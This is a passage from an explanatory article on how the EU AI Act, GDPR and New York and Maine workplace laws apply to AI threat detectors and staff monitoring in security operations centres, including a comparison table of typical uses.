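- Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26): the system must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
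- Notice (Article 26): an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.
- Explanation (Article 86): a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask what part the AI played in it.

A detector in service before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is an open question whether years of retraining on analysts' feedback could add up to a significant change.

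Some provisions already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition at work, with limited exceptions, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, so a SOC shouldn't try to spot angry insiders by their voices or faces. The July amendment doesn't oblige a SOC to check for bias, but it lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. It mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the night-shift loop.

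The table shows how far the two laws reach in typical cases:

| SOC use | GDPR | AI Act high-risk duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning files for malware | Only where the data relate to identifiable people | No |
| Scoring staff behaviour solely to protect company assets | Yes | Probably not |
| Using that score in discipline | Yes, and Article 22 if no person really decides | Yes |
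| Locking an account automatically | Yes, and Article 22 if the effect is significant | Not for that reason alone |
| AI ranking of analysts for their personnel files | Yes | Yes |
| Showing analysts their own results privately | Yes | Probably not |

The AI Act may therefore impose stricter rules on a dashboard that ranks analysts than on the detector that watches everyone else. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the Act's product-safety approach doesn't adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers. The accountant's case supports this criticism. A detector could meet every technical requirement and still leave an employee unable to answer an accusation, so the company needs its own process for employees to challenge accusations, whether or not the Act applies.

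### New York and Maine

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Gelman and colleagues describe the workplace laws of 28 states as a patchwork. In New York, private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use must give new employees written notice and have them acknowledge it. The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of traffic, don't target a particular individual and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. This exemption would normally cover a spam filter, but probably not a detector that profiles each employee.

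Maine's 2026 law goes further and requires employers to state what kind of monitoring they use, what data they collect and why, and to tell job applicants about the monitoring during interviews. It also limits surveillance in employees' homes and lets employees refuse access to their personal accounts.

Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York's notice law would entitle the accountant to know that the company monitors internet use, but it sets no retention period and gives no right to see the evidence or correct the record.
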